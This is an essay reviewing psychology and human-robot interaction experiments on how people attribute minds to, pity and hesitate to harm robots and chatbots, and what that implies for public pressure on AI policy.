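# What experiments on how people treat robots predict about pressure on AI policy

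## How people come to treat machines as social beings, and how researchers measure it

In the early 1990s, students at Stanford University took a lesson on a desktop computer, which then tested them and praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer on that same machine, and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave it higher ratings. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, interpreted the difference as politeness, like the tact people show when an author asks what they thought of the book. For AI policy, the result raises the question of whether people who are polite to a machine will also press companies and lawmakers on its behalf.

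For three decades, psychologists and robotics researchers have studied how people respond socially to desktop computers, chatbots and social robots, which are built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. Most of their experiments record what one person feels or does in a single session. Policy pressure means demands from users, the public or organised groups that push a company or lawmaker to act. Predicting it from laboratory behaviour requires several assumptions about what people believe, feel and want, and researchers have tested some of these far better than others.

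### Social rules without belief in a mind

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass concluded from thirty-five studies of computers, television and other media that people apply to machines the social rules they apply to one another. Researchers call this claim "computers are social actors", or CASA. Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation. They argued that for almost all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, so people never needed to check. A computer that asks questions and gives praise provides enough social cues to trigger these social responses, even if it shows only text.

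According to CASA, people don't need to believe a computer is alive to respond to it socially. They do so even while knowing that computers have no feelings and thinking it unreasonable to treat one as if it did. CASA therefore differs from anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Reeves and Nass regarded anthropomorphism as a rare mistake, and Nass and Moon, in a later review of the experiments, likewise concluded that it could not explain the results.

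The difference matters for policy because someone who is polite out of habit to a thing she knows is not sentient has no obvious reason to campaign for it. Reeves and Nass also thought that people can overcome the response by reasoning, though this takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or distracted. Writing to a legislator presumably leaves more room for reasoning than filling in a form on a screen. Reeves and Nass do repeat one story that points the other way. At a congressional hearing on television violence, the entertainer Shari Lewis had her puppet, Lamb Chop, make a statement, and a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with it.

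The politeness finding has not held up well. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 participants at a Dutch university, following the original scripts. In the 1990s, ratings given on the same computer averaged 5.6 out of 10, and those given on the different one averaged 4.5. In the repeat, both averages were 5.7.

Researchers compare such results by effect size. The usual measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary around their average. A d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the original experiment the averages differed by 1.1 points, and the published test statistic implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7, so d was about 1.6, twice the threshold for a large effect. In the repeat, d was −0.03. But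 the original groups had only ten people each, and in groups that small, chance alone commonly moves d by 0.4 or 0.5 in either direction. The repeat had enough people to rule out anything near the original effect, but it could have missed a small effect of 0.2.

Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers mainly for e-mail and word processing, and a machine that commented on their answers was strange to them. If that is right, social responses to chatbots and robots should also fade as people get used to them. But the experiment tested only one old technology, and Heyselaar concedes that participants today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite on both machines. The ratings fit this second explanation rather well, since both averages are close to the original "polite" score and well above the "honest" one, although comparing scores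 collected thirty years apart is shaky.

Shechtman and Horowitz had earlier challenged CASA in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, a laboratory experiment in which people behaved differently in typed conversations with computers than in those with people. This makes it hard to defend the strong form of CASA, in which everyone responds to every medium just as they would to a person. A weaker form may still hold for machines that talk, move or plead, but only experiments on those machines can settle that.

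### Why some people see more of a human in a machine than others do

Anthropomorphism has a theory of its own, which the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. It names three things that make people more likely to anthropomorphise, which Waytz restates in a later chapter, *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*:

- *Elicited agent knowledge* is how readily the idea of a human comes to mind. A face or a voice brings it closer.
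- *Effectance motivation* is the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. A device that behaves erratically invites an explanation in terms of what it "wants".
- *Sociality motivation* is the desire for company. People who lack human contact may find a substitute in things.

Sociality motivation matters most directly for policy. If lonely people see machines as more human, then the users of companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems used as a friend, partner or confidant, may include many people disposed to defend the chatbots. Early evidence supported the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. In *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), Epley and colleagues reported three studies in which people who were chronically lonely, or who had been made to feel lonely, attributed more human qualities to gadgets or pets, or believed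 more strongly in supernatural beings. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* found the same link in 178 people, and also found that thinking about a close relationship weakened the tendency to anthropomorphize.

The largest test, however, found weak to no support for the idea that lonelier people anthropomorphize more. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, surveyed 885 Americans under a plan that reviewers had approved before the data were collected. As Chambers (2024) points out in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, the study tested only the correlation and did not address the experiments that induce loneliness. Later results from such experiments have been mixed.

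How much we can conclude from this failed replication depends on the questionnaire. In a published answer to their reviewer, *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, the replication team reported that many participants gave the lowest possible answers and that several measures of anthropomorphism barely correlated with each other. The gadgets also came from the 2008 study, and few people may now see a mind in an alarm clock that runs away. The team argues, reasonably, that if they had updated the gadgets and still found no effect, critics would have blamed the update.

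So the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism is unproven for gadgets and an open question for chatbots. The same data did support another part of the theory, that people anthropomorphise gadgets less when they feel in control of them. Wanting company may be a better predictor than being lonely. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that participants with a stronger desire to connect socially anthropomorphised their chatbot more.

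### Two dimensions of mind

People can attribute many human traits to a machine, such as intelligence, without thinking that it deserves anything. The attributions that matter for moral treatment are part of mind perception, the extent to which people see an entity as able to think and act (agency) and to feel (experience). Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that because nobody can inspect another mind directly, its existence is for practical purposes a matter of perception. Two people can therefore disagree widely about the same entity.

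The two dimensions come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website completed 2,399 surveys in which they compared pairs drawn from thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and the social robot Kismet. Each survey concerned one capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, formed a group they called experience. Self-control, planning, memory and four others formed a second group, agency. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

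Participants judged which of two characters it would be more painful to harm. Their answers correlated 0.85 with experience, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and only 0.26 with agency. Judgments about which character more deserved punishment showed the reverse pattern, correlating 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. We can wrong something for its own sake only if things can go badly for it, and they can't go badly for a being that feels nothing. Moral consideration, which means treating an entity's interests as mattering for its own sake, therefore depends largely on experience. The correlations come from averages for thirteen characters, only one of them a machine, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

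In a newer survey covering many more machines, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 people in the United States rate fourteen AI systems and twelve other entities from 0 to 100. Among the AI systems, perceived experience had more than twice the effect of perceived agency on whether people thought an entity deserved moral concern and would be wronged by harm. But participants attributed little experience to any of the AI systems. ChatGPT's experience score did not differ reliably from a rock's, and the highest-scoring AI system, a robotic puppy named Jennie, reached 17, far below an ant's score.

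Jennie nevertheless scored 36 for moral concern. Some of that may be ordinary dislike of breaking things, since the rock scored 12. The method may partly explain the low scores, because participants saw only a picture and two sentences and never interacted with the machine. Ladak and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both dimensions after reading three short exchanges with it.

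### What the measures can and cannot show

If Reeves and Nass are right that people cannot report their own social responses to machines, questionnaires alone are not enough. Researchers also measure how long people take to respond, observe what they do and record their physiological reactions.

*Hesitation time* is the number of seconds a person takes to act after being told to harm or switch off a robot. Measuring it doesn't require participants to introspect, and it can reveal reluctance even in those who go on to obey. But it doesn't show why they delayed. A person may pause out of pity, out of surprise, or to check that she heard the instruction correctly. In the switching-off experiments, where some robots make a scripted plea or protest, part of the delay may come from curiosity about what the robot will do next.

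*Refusal* is closer to what policy is about, since the person accepts some friction with the experimenter for the robot's sake. But people also refuse because they fear breaking something expensive. Those who comply may feel bad about it and still defer to the person in charge. Because refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, researchers also need more participants to detect a difference between groups than they would with a graded measure.

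Researchers measure *bodily arousal* by recording sweat on the skin or heart rate. *Human–Robot Interaction*, a standard textbook by Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues (2024), presents a model in which every emotion combines arousal with valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. Skin sensors measure only arousal, so a jump in the signal while a robot is "suffering" shows that the scene affected the viewer, but not whether the viewer felt distress, amusement or fright at the noise.

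*Brain signals* let researchers directly compare responses to a hurt robot and a hurt human. Electrodes on the scalp measure accurately when the brain responds, and scanners show which regions are active. Similar activity suggests similar processing, but most brain regions take part in many tasks, so activity in one region does not prove empathy. Participants in a scanner also lie still and watch, so their brain activity is weak evidence of what they would do in a room with the robot.

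*Questionnaires* are the only tool for asking people directly about perceived mind. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, separate how humanlike a robot's design is from what people attribute to it. They note that the anthropomorphism items in the Godspeed questionnaire, one of the standard instruments, mix the two, so a robot can score as "anthropomorphised" partly because it has a face. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, object to items such as the capacity for hunger, which people will deny to any robot even when they sense some kind of mind in it. The two dimensions of perceived mind also don't always emerge from the answers. In one experiment in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, the answers sorted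 into three groups until the researchers set the analysis to produce two.

In many experiments, a hidden operator chooses the robot's words and movements while the participant believes it is acting alone. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. Bartneck and colleagues write that robots that can keep up an unfolding interaction with all sorts of people have proved harder to build than anyone expected. Using an operator also ensures that every participant gets the same plea at the same moment. However, the experiment then measures reactions to a robot more capable than the one in the room. Current AI systems can hold the conversation unaided, but then each participant hears different words, and the experimenter loses some control over what caused the reaction.

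### From cue to demand

Five steps connect a robot's plea to a change in the law. A machine gives a *cue*, such as a face or a cry. A person *attributes a mind* to it, *feels* something for it, and *acts*, perhaps by refusing to switch it off. Finally, the person makes a *policy demand* of the company that runs the machine or of a legislature.

Each link needs its own evidence, partly because people can skip links. In CASA, people go straight from cue to act without attributing a mind to the machine, so a polite act is poor evidence that they saw one. Correlations can also weaken along a chain. Suppose that each link correlates 0.5 with the next, which would be a strong result in psychology, and that the earlier links influence the later ones only through the chain. The correlation between the cue and the policy demand is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06, so the cue barely predicts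 the demand even though every link is real.

Recent evidence suggests that the link between how people see AI and the policies they prefer is weak. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 people, who read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Reading that it was sentient led people to see more mind in it and to grant AI in general more moral consideration, but the effect on their policy preferences was inconsistent across the experiments. Autonomy had no effect on those preferences. It did make AI seem more threatening, and people who feel threatened by a machine may well ask lawmakers to restrain it.

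## How a robot's body, shape and movement change what people feel for it

The most obvious cue that could make people feel more for a robot than for a chatbot is its body. Embodiment means having a physical body in the same space as the person, rather than appearing on a screen or only as text or voice. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) points out that most robots built for social interaction do no physical work, so it is not obvious what they gain over a cheaper character on a screen. The worry for AI policy is that the AI systems with the most users have no bodies. If people feel much only for machines they can stand next to, few will ever feel much for those systems.

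### The same robot in the room, on video and in simulation

Researchers test the effect of a robot's body by keeping its words and behaviour the same and changing only how people meet it. In an experiment published in 2011, participants moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. Both groups readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it, but those who had it in the room were more likely to carry out an unusual request and gave it more personal space. Gestures are harder to read in a flat picture, but the difference in compliance remained when the researchers used a video with three-dimensional information that made the gestures clear. People may have kept some of the extra distance out of ordinary caution around a machine that could bump into them.

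Kiesler and colleagues found that people who heard health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack than people who got the same advice from a video of the robot or from an on-screen character.

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experimental works of this kind. Robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on a screen, and people saw them more positively, whether the screen showed a video feed of the same robot or an animated counterpart. But people responded the same way to a physical robot shown on a screen as to a virtual character on a screen. Li concludes that a robot's presence in the room matters, and that having a body somewhere else matters little. The survey counted the directions of the effects but did not average their sizes, so it does not measure how large the advantage of presence is.

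*Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2004) reports two earlier studies that point to a different conclusion. The first found that people responded differently to a robot and to an animated character. The second found that people reacted similarly to the robot whether or not it was in the same place as them. On that account, people care whether the robot is real, and one seen over a video link still counts. The disagreement with Li's survey matters for any robot that people know only from footage. Li's survey covers far more experiments, which is a good reason to prefer its answer on persuasion and liking, but that answer may not apply to whether people feel sorry for a robot.

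*A Simulated Robot versus a Real Robot*, Seo's 2015 master's thesis at the University of Manitoba, tested pity directly. Each participant sat alone with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and played Sudoku with it while a hidden operator chose its words. The research team's Robohub article, *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?*, reports that the robot then caught a virus, behaved more and more strangely, and said it was afraid of being reset and losing its memory. A researcher then erased it, and it introduced itself again in a new voice. Participants rated their feelings on 24 adjectives, each from 1 to 5, for a total between 24 and 120.

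Twelve people met the physical robot, fourteen met an animated version on a screen, and thirteen saw the animated version in mixed reality, on a see-through device that made it appear to stand on the real table. Average empathy was 66 for the physical robot, 55 for the on-screen one and 56 in mixed reality. The difference between the physical and on-screen robots is large, with a d of about 0.9, but because the groups were so small, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.7.

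At least one later paper has this result backwards. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, cite it as showing higher empathy for a virtual robot than for a physical one. The thesis gives the opposite, and so does the team's summary on Robohub, which puts empathy for the real robot about 10% higher. (The 10% is the difference as a share of the whole scale.)

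The groups differed in more than the robot's body. As Seo acknowledges, the simulated robots made no gear noise and took up less of the participants' field of view. Participants were also probably not assigned at random between the physical robot and the simulations. Before the main comparison, Seo checked the scenario on 24 people. Half of them saw the robot fall ill and lose its memory, and they averaged 66. The other half played with a healthy robot until a researcher stopped the session for lack of time, and they averaged 55. The first group's average, standard deviation and standard error are identical to those of the physical-robot group in the main comparison, so the two groups are probably the same twelve people. If those twelve were unusually soft-hearted, that could account for both findings.

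When the researcher erased a simulated robot, people reported about as much empathy (55 and 56) as others had reported for a physical robot that nothing bad had happened to (55). Seo raises the possibility that people feel no extra empathy when a simulation suffers. A statistical test she ran afterward supports this, but she says only an experiment designed to test it could settle the question.

### Human shape

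Most of the evidence on a robot's shape comes from pictures and video, so the robot's physical presence does not affect the comparison. In *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2009) showed people videos of humans mistreating robots that ranged from mechanical to humanlike. The researchers asked participants how sorry they felt for each robot and which one they would save in an earthquake. People empathised more with the humanlike robots. In the web-based version, 120 people saw four robots, and a person's general ability to empathise did not predict how much they felt for the robots.

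People answering the earthquake question may want to save a humanoid robot because it looks expensive, rather than out of sympathy. Asking people how sorry they feel avoids that problem but depends on honest answers.

Other experiments found similar results with different tasks. In a 2008 paper, people played a computer game in which they could praise or punish their partners. They treated machine-like robots the same as computers and humans, but praised very humanlike or animal-like robots more than any of these and punished them less. However, hardly any players believed that they were playing with a robot, so the result may reflect the pictures they saw more than their views about robots. Nijssen and colleagues found that people facing moral dilemmas were less willing to sacrifice humanlike robots than mechanical ones.

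The evidence is less clear on whether the shape has to be human. Küster and colleagues found that people thought it was worse to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-shaped one. But of the AI systems Ladak and colleagues asked about, people attributed the most experience to Jennie, a robotic puppy.

Making a robot more humanlike may also put people off. According to the *uncanny valley* hypothesis, people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, but recoil from those that look almost human. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, could not settle whether the recoil happens, because few of the studies had used highly humanlike robots. The meta-analysis also relied on the Godspeed questionnaire, which has the flaw that Phillips and de Visser identified.

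### Ranking a humanlike body against other features

The experiments on shape don't show how much a machine's shape matters compared with its behavior. A conjoint experiment can compare many features at once. Market researchers use the method to learn which features make people choose a product. Each participant reads two full descriptions and picks one. A computer sets the features in each description at random, so over thousands of choices the features other than the one being studied even out. The researcher then subtracts how often people picked descriptions without that feature from how often they picked descriptions with it. The difference is called the average marginal component effect.

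In a 2024 conjoint experiment, 1,163 people in the United States read about pairs of AI systems and chose which one it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices. The researchers studied eleven features but showed each person only seven, to keep the task manageable. They described the features as behaviour, saying that an AI "expresses emotions" rather than that it feels them, so that people who think machines cannot feel could still answer.

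The table shows the effects of ten of the levels the researchers tested. The effects of the two kinds of body are relative to an AI with no physical body. The other eight are for an AI that has the feature "to a great extent", relative to one without it.

| Feature of the AI | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
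| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Has a robot-like body | 6.6 |

Since people always chose one of two systems, the average AI had a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance was roughly 42% for an AI with no body and about 58% for one with a humanlike body. Expressing emotions had a larger effect, raising the chance from about 39% to 61%. The effects of a humanlike body and cooperation were too close to tell apart, but both were clearly larger than the effect of autonomy.

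A robot-like body added less than half as much as a humanlike one, so people reading a description seem to respond more to a machine's human shape than to its having a body at all. This doesn't contradict Li's finding about presence, because participants in the conjoint experiment read the words "human-like physical body" in a table and weren't in a room with a machine.

The researchers were struck that four of the top five features concern how well an AI behaves towards people, because earlier work had treated the capacity to feel as central to moral concern. They suggest that people see AI as a threat and so extend concern only to systems that show good intentions. That would fit Pauketat and colleagues' finding that autonomy makes AI seem more threatening. They also doubt that the humanlike body increased concern by making people see a mind, since the descriptions already included other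 signs of mind, such as emotion expression. I find this argument less convincing than they do. Random assignment separates the effects of the features, but it cannot stop participants from imagining a richer inner life when an AI has a humanlike body.

The method can rank features, but it is a poor measure of how much people care overall, because someone who thinks it's fine to smash either machine still has to pick one.

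The table doesn't cover movement, and the evidence on it is thin. Chernyak and Gary found that children gave more moral consideration to a robot dog that seemed to move by itself than to one controlled by a person, but that difference is closer to one of autonomy than of movement. Darling and colleagues had adults watch a small insect-like toy that either crawled about or lay still, and the movement made no significant difference to how long they hesitated before striking it. Designers often assume that lifelike motion makes people care about a robot, and this may be true of machines with a wider range of movement than a toy insect.

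### Watching someone hurt a robot

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed people videos of someone torturing a robot or treating it normally, measured their physiological arousal and asked how they felt. According to Darling and colleagues' summary, people were more aroused by the torture video and reported more negative emotions. These reports suggest that the arousal was distress. People with higher trait empathy reacted more strongly, but Riek and colleagues did not find this in their web-based experiment. The two teams may have measured different aspects of empathy.

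People flinch when someone smashes a car, so a strong reaction to on-screen violence against a robot does not show that the viewer is treating the robot as a victim. Brain studies test this more directly. Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots* reported that brain patterns linked with empathy for humans also occur when people see someone treat a robot harshly. Later summaries add that the response is significantly stronger when a human is treated harshly. Suzuki and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and also found evidence that people empathise with robots in painful situations.

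An experiment on facial expression, published in 2020, found the same pattern in what people said. They responded to robots in similar ways to a human, but less intensely. How strongly they felt, and how much pain they attributed to a mistreated robot, depended on how expressive its face was. The researchers' explanation is that people react emotionally before they reflect. They take the feeling as a sign that the robot's distress is real, and pay less attention to the fact that it is only a robot. If the researchers are right, the effect should weaken when people have time to think, but the experiment did not test that.

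The newest evidence comes from *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which showed each of 201 people one of three videos of robot abuse already circulating online. Each clip was about 35 seconds long. In one, a person breaks the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot so that it keeps falling over. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a humanoid robot made by the company Unitree.

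Average anger was 4.19 for the two-legged robot, 4.12 for the humanoid and 3.04 for the spider. The first two each differ from the spider by about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium effect. Guilt followed the same order. The paper describes it as significantly higher for both of the more humanlike robots, but its comparison of the humanoid with the spider falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Software that read the viewers' faces through their webcams detected the most anger for the two-legged robot, but this averaged only 0.42 brief expressions per viewer, so a handful of expressive people could have produced the difference.

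Yang and colleagues attribute these results to human likeness, but the clips also differ in what people do to the robot. Kicking and taunting look like bullying, whereas some viewers took the removal of legs one at a time for an engineering test. To isolate the effect of shape, the researchers would have needed to film the same mistreatment of each robot.

The researchers also argue that an eerie appearance makes people more protective, because the two-legged robot gave viewers the most spine-tingling feelings and drew the most anger in their facial expressions. But viewers rated that robot and the humanoid about equally human, which makes it hard to place one in the uncanny valley and the other beyond it. The paper also describes the third robot inconsistently. It is "fully humanoid" in the description of the videos, but a four-legged, animal-like machine in the analysis of written answers,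 which reports a debate about "quasi-animal rights". The humanoid description is presumably correct, since one viewer of that clip objected to protecting a toaster just because it "now resembles a human being".

*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, January 2026) reports results from 201 people who watched clips of a spider, a two-legged robot and a humanoid, identified as the Unitree G1. This is almost certainly the same experiment as in the earlier paper, so the two are best counted as one study. The average age, the numbers of men and women, the ratings of how human each robot seemed and the average anger all match, although the new paper mentions the earlier one only as previous research.

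The 2026 paper adds a questionnaire on moral values. The researchers scored people as more "progressive" the further they put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, then split them into two halves by score. The effect of the robot's shape on anger and on willingness to interact with it did not differ significantly between the halves. The paper's claim that values shape how people reason about robots therefore rests on the researchers' reading of written answers.

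In those answers, both the more progressive and the less progressive halves rejected special legal protection for the spider, according to the 2026 paper. "Robots already have protection," one person wrote. "It's called 'property law'." About 40% of the less progressive people who saw one of the other robots favoured some legal protection. The more progressive people who saw those robots tended to say that protection should depend on future developments, such as robots becoming sentient.

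These answers are weak evidence that a robot's shape can change people's policy views after 35 seconds of video. As before, the clips also differed in the kind of abuse. In their first paper, the researchers had found, in what appear to be the same answers, a strong argument for regulating the treatment of spider robots, on the ground that cruelty to machines might lead to cruelty to living things. If the same team can sort the answers in two ways, the 40% is best taken as a rough indication. Supporting a law in a text box straight after an upsetting clip also commits the viewer to nothing.

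### Feeling for a machine with no body in the room

People can act on a robot's behalf even without seeing it move. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (2024), 220 people recruited through the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk saw a still picture of a robot called Kuri, with captions giving its words. Kuri was trying to shop while its sight and mobility failed, and it asked for help at each of 24 steps. Each person read a sad, funny or neutral version of the story. People who read the sad version helped for longer before their first refusal, and their odds of helping at every step were about 3.3 times as high as with the neutral version. The funny version made no reliable difference.

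The sad story had a limited effect. It did not increase the total number of times people helped, counting those who refused once and later came back. It also did not raise the empathy people reported afterwards, although the paper's abstract suggests it did. The best sign that pity played a part in helping comes from a pilot with 308 people, in which 87% of those who helped said they felt sorry for the robot. But anyone who refused in the pilot left the study at once, so some people may have refused out of boredom.

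In the same experiment, people who called themselves more familiar with robots helped more often and agreed more with statements such as "I felt for the robot". This hints that people may not grow tired of such robots. If social responses to machines depended on novelty, as Heyselaar proposed for desktop computers, people who know robots well should care less. The researchers suggest that people may learn to empathize with robots. I suspect the results instead reflect some people's tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts in front of them, since the link with reported empathy appeared for the positively worded statements. Such people would claim to be familiar with robots, click "yes" when asked for help and say that they felt for the robot.

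*Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review of the field, opens with HitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot whose destruction upset people around the world. HitchBOT had a body, but nearly everyone who mourned it knew it only through pictures and stories.

This makes physical presence less important to policy pressure than the experiments might suggest. People are more likely to do what a robot asks when it is physically present, and there is limited evidence, from Seo, that they also pity it more. But in a public dispute over how a company treats its machines, most voters and legislators would see the machines only on a screen, if at all, and people already report anger and guilt after watching a short clip. A text-only system can still express emotions and cooperate, which mattered at least as much as a humanlike body in the conjoint experiment. So the lack of a body is no reason to expect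 users to be indifferent to chatbots, and some have become deeply attached to them.

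## Whether people will hit, break or torment a robot

People can report pity for a robot in a video without giving anything up. In a harder test, researchers put a robot in front of a person, hand over a mallet and tell the person to hit the robot. Most people obey, so the evidence for reluctance has to come from how they obey, especially how long they wait, and from what they say afterwards.

### A toy, a mallet and a story

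In 2015, Darling and colleagues ran this test on 101 people recruited through university mailing lists. They told participants only that the study was about humans and robots. Each participant first watched the insect-like toy, a Hexbug Nano, in a small enclosure. The experimenter then fixed the toy to a board with a hidden magnet, put a mallet in the participant's dominant hand and told them to strike the toy.

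The researchers varied whether the toy crawled about or lay still, and whether participants read one of two short texts about it or nothing at all. This made six groups of 16 to 18 people. One text introduced the toy as Frank, who was friendly but easily distracted, liked the colour red and had been excited since playing with some other bugs. The other text called it "this object" and said it had been around the laboratory for a few months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The experimenter told people who had read about Frank to strike "Frank", and everyone else to strike "the object".

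Hesitation time ran from the end of the instruction to the blow. If a participant asked a question that showed a misunderstanding, the researchers restarted the clock after answering, but a question like "Will it hurt him?" did not restart it. Anyone who refused to strike was given a time one second longer than the longest recorded. The statistical tests use only the order of the times, so the exact time assigned to refusals doesn't affect them. It does affect the averages, and the paper doesn't report how many people refused.

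People who read no story waited 3.53 seconds on average, compared with 5.44 for those who read about Frank and 6.06 for those who read about the object's past. People waited an average of 4.84 seconds when the toy crawled and 5.13 when it lay still, which was not a significant difference.

The evidence that the stories had an effect is weaker than these averages suggest. Darling and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got p-values just under 0.045 and 0.047. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the stories had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. One-tailed tests are defensible here because the researchers had predicted longer waits, but the usual two-tailed tests would have roughly doubled both p-values, putting them above 0.05.

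The stories mattered more when the toy lay still. In those groups, people waited an average of 6.45 seconds before striking if they had heard a story and 2.58 if they had not. This difference would remain statistically significant with both a two-tailed test and a correction for the four comparisons the researchers made. When the toy crawled, the averages were 5.05 and 4.44, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they went back over the data, and they are unsure of the reason. Some participants said they disliked cockroaches, and others may have found the toy's crawling simpler than Frank's biography had led them to expect. Only about 17 people saw a still toy without a story, so a few who struck immediately could also have widened the gap.

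The most informative result is that more compassionate participants hesitated longer. After the mallet task, participants filled in a standard questionnaire that includes a scale for empathic concern, a person's general tendency to feel compassion for others. The half with higher scores on this scale waited 6.39 seconds on average, and the other half waited 3.55. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the more compassionate half would wait longer than one from the other half about 65% of the time. This result would remain significant in a two-tailed test, even after a correction for the three scales the researchers tried. The other two scales measure how absorbed people get in fictional characters and how anxious they feel when others suffer, and neither was reliably related to hesitation.

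The link to compassion matters because it helps separate pity from reluctance to break something valuable. A story may make a toy seem more sophisticated and therefore more expensive, and earlier experiments could not rule this out as the reason people hesitated. But compassionate people have no obvious reason to put a higher price on a toy than other people do, so if they wait longer, pity is probably part of the reason. One participant said they hesitated out of sympathy, because they too had been at the laboratory for only a few months.

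It is less certain whom people pitied. A kind person might not want to smash Frank because the laboratory's staff, who had apparently kept it around for months, were fond of it. People also answered questions about their character after they were asked to strike the toy. The researchers assumed that striking it would not change the answers, but someone who has just balked at hitting Frank may rate herself as more soft-hearted than she would have beforehand.

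Darling and colleagues also argue that stories make people hesitate longer by arousing empathy, which is plausible, but their evidence is weak. Among people who saw a motionless toy, hesitation correlated 0.37 with empathic concern if they had read a story and −0.12 if they had not. The difference is barely significant, and the researchers looked for it in the groups where they had already seen the largest effect of stories. The group without a story was also so small that its true correlation could easily be moderate in either direction.

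### What people think about while they hesitate

Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, doubted that hesitation before hitting a robot is a good measure of pity, and interviewed people about their hesitation. The 65 participants, aged 18 to 83, lived in Glasgow. Each spent ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. They drew it, watched it play an imaginary saxophone and answered its questions about a shopping list, while an experimenter behind a screen triggered its lines.

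After a computer task, the experimenter gave each person safety goggles and a mallet. She said that this Pepper was one of ten "shatterproof" robots, built to break safely and be easy to repair, and asked the person to hit it hard on the head once. Pepper costs too much to smash, so she stopped people once they stood up to do it. Three people refused, which meant protesting three times, and 44 got up without any protest. The table shows how many people mentioned some of the more common thoughts and feelings, and many mentioned more than one.

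| What people mentioned | Number (of 65) |
|---|---|
| Needing time to take in the task | 30 |
| Dislike of destroying property | 30 |
| The cost of the robot | 25 |
| The waste | 19 |
| The mallet, which was unexpectedly heavy | 18 |
| A feeling of connection to Pepper | 16 |
| Fear that Pepper would react | 13 |
| How to do the most damage | 7 |

Judged only by how long they took to act, the seven people in the last row would all seem reluctant, although one of them was working out how to break Pepper beyond repair. Six others paused to decide whether the instruction was a joke. Three remembered Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and wondered whether they were in a similar one.

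These doubts weaken Darling's experiment less than Riddoch and Cross's own. Darling and colleagues used a small toy and gave every participant one as payment, so cost is less of a worry than with a large humanoid robot. Their instruction was one short sentence, and restarting the clock removed at least the confusion that people voiced, whereas the Glasgow participants had to follow a speech about shatterproofing. Obedience cannot explain the difference between the groups either, because everyone heard an order from an experimenter and the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

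Surprise is a harder explanation to dismiss. An instruction to strike "Frank", given to people who have just read about his favourite colour, is odder than an instruction to strike an object, and may take longer to absorb. But the people who read the impersonal story were told to strike "the object" and waited just as long. Surprise also gives no reason to expect compassionate people to wait longer than others. The length of the delay therefore should not be read as an amount of pity, but comparisons between people given the same instruction can still be informative.

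Riddoch and Cross did measure empathy. The ten participants who spoke of a bond or friendship with Pepper scored no differently from the other 55 on questionnaires about empathy, attitudes to robots and the tendency to anthropomorphise. This does not necessarily contradict Darling's result, because the comparison concerns attachment rather than hesitation, and with only ten people in one group it could have missed a sizeable difference.

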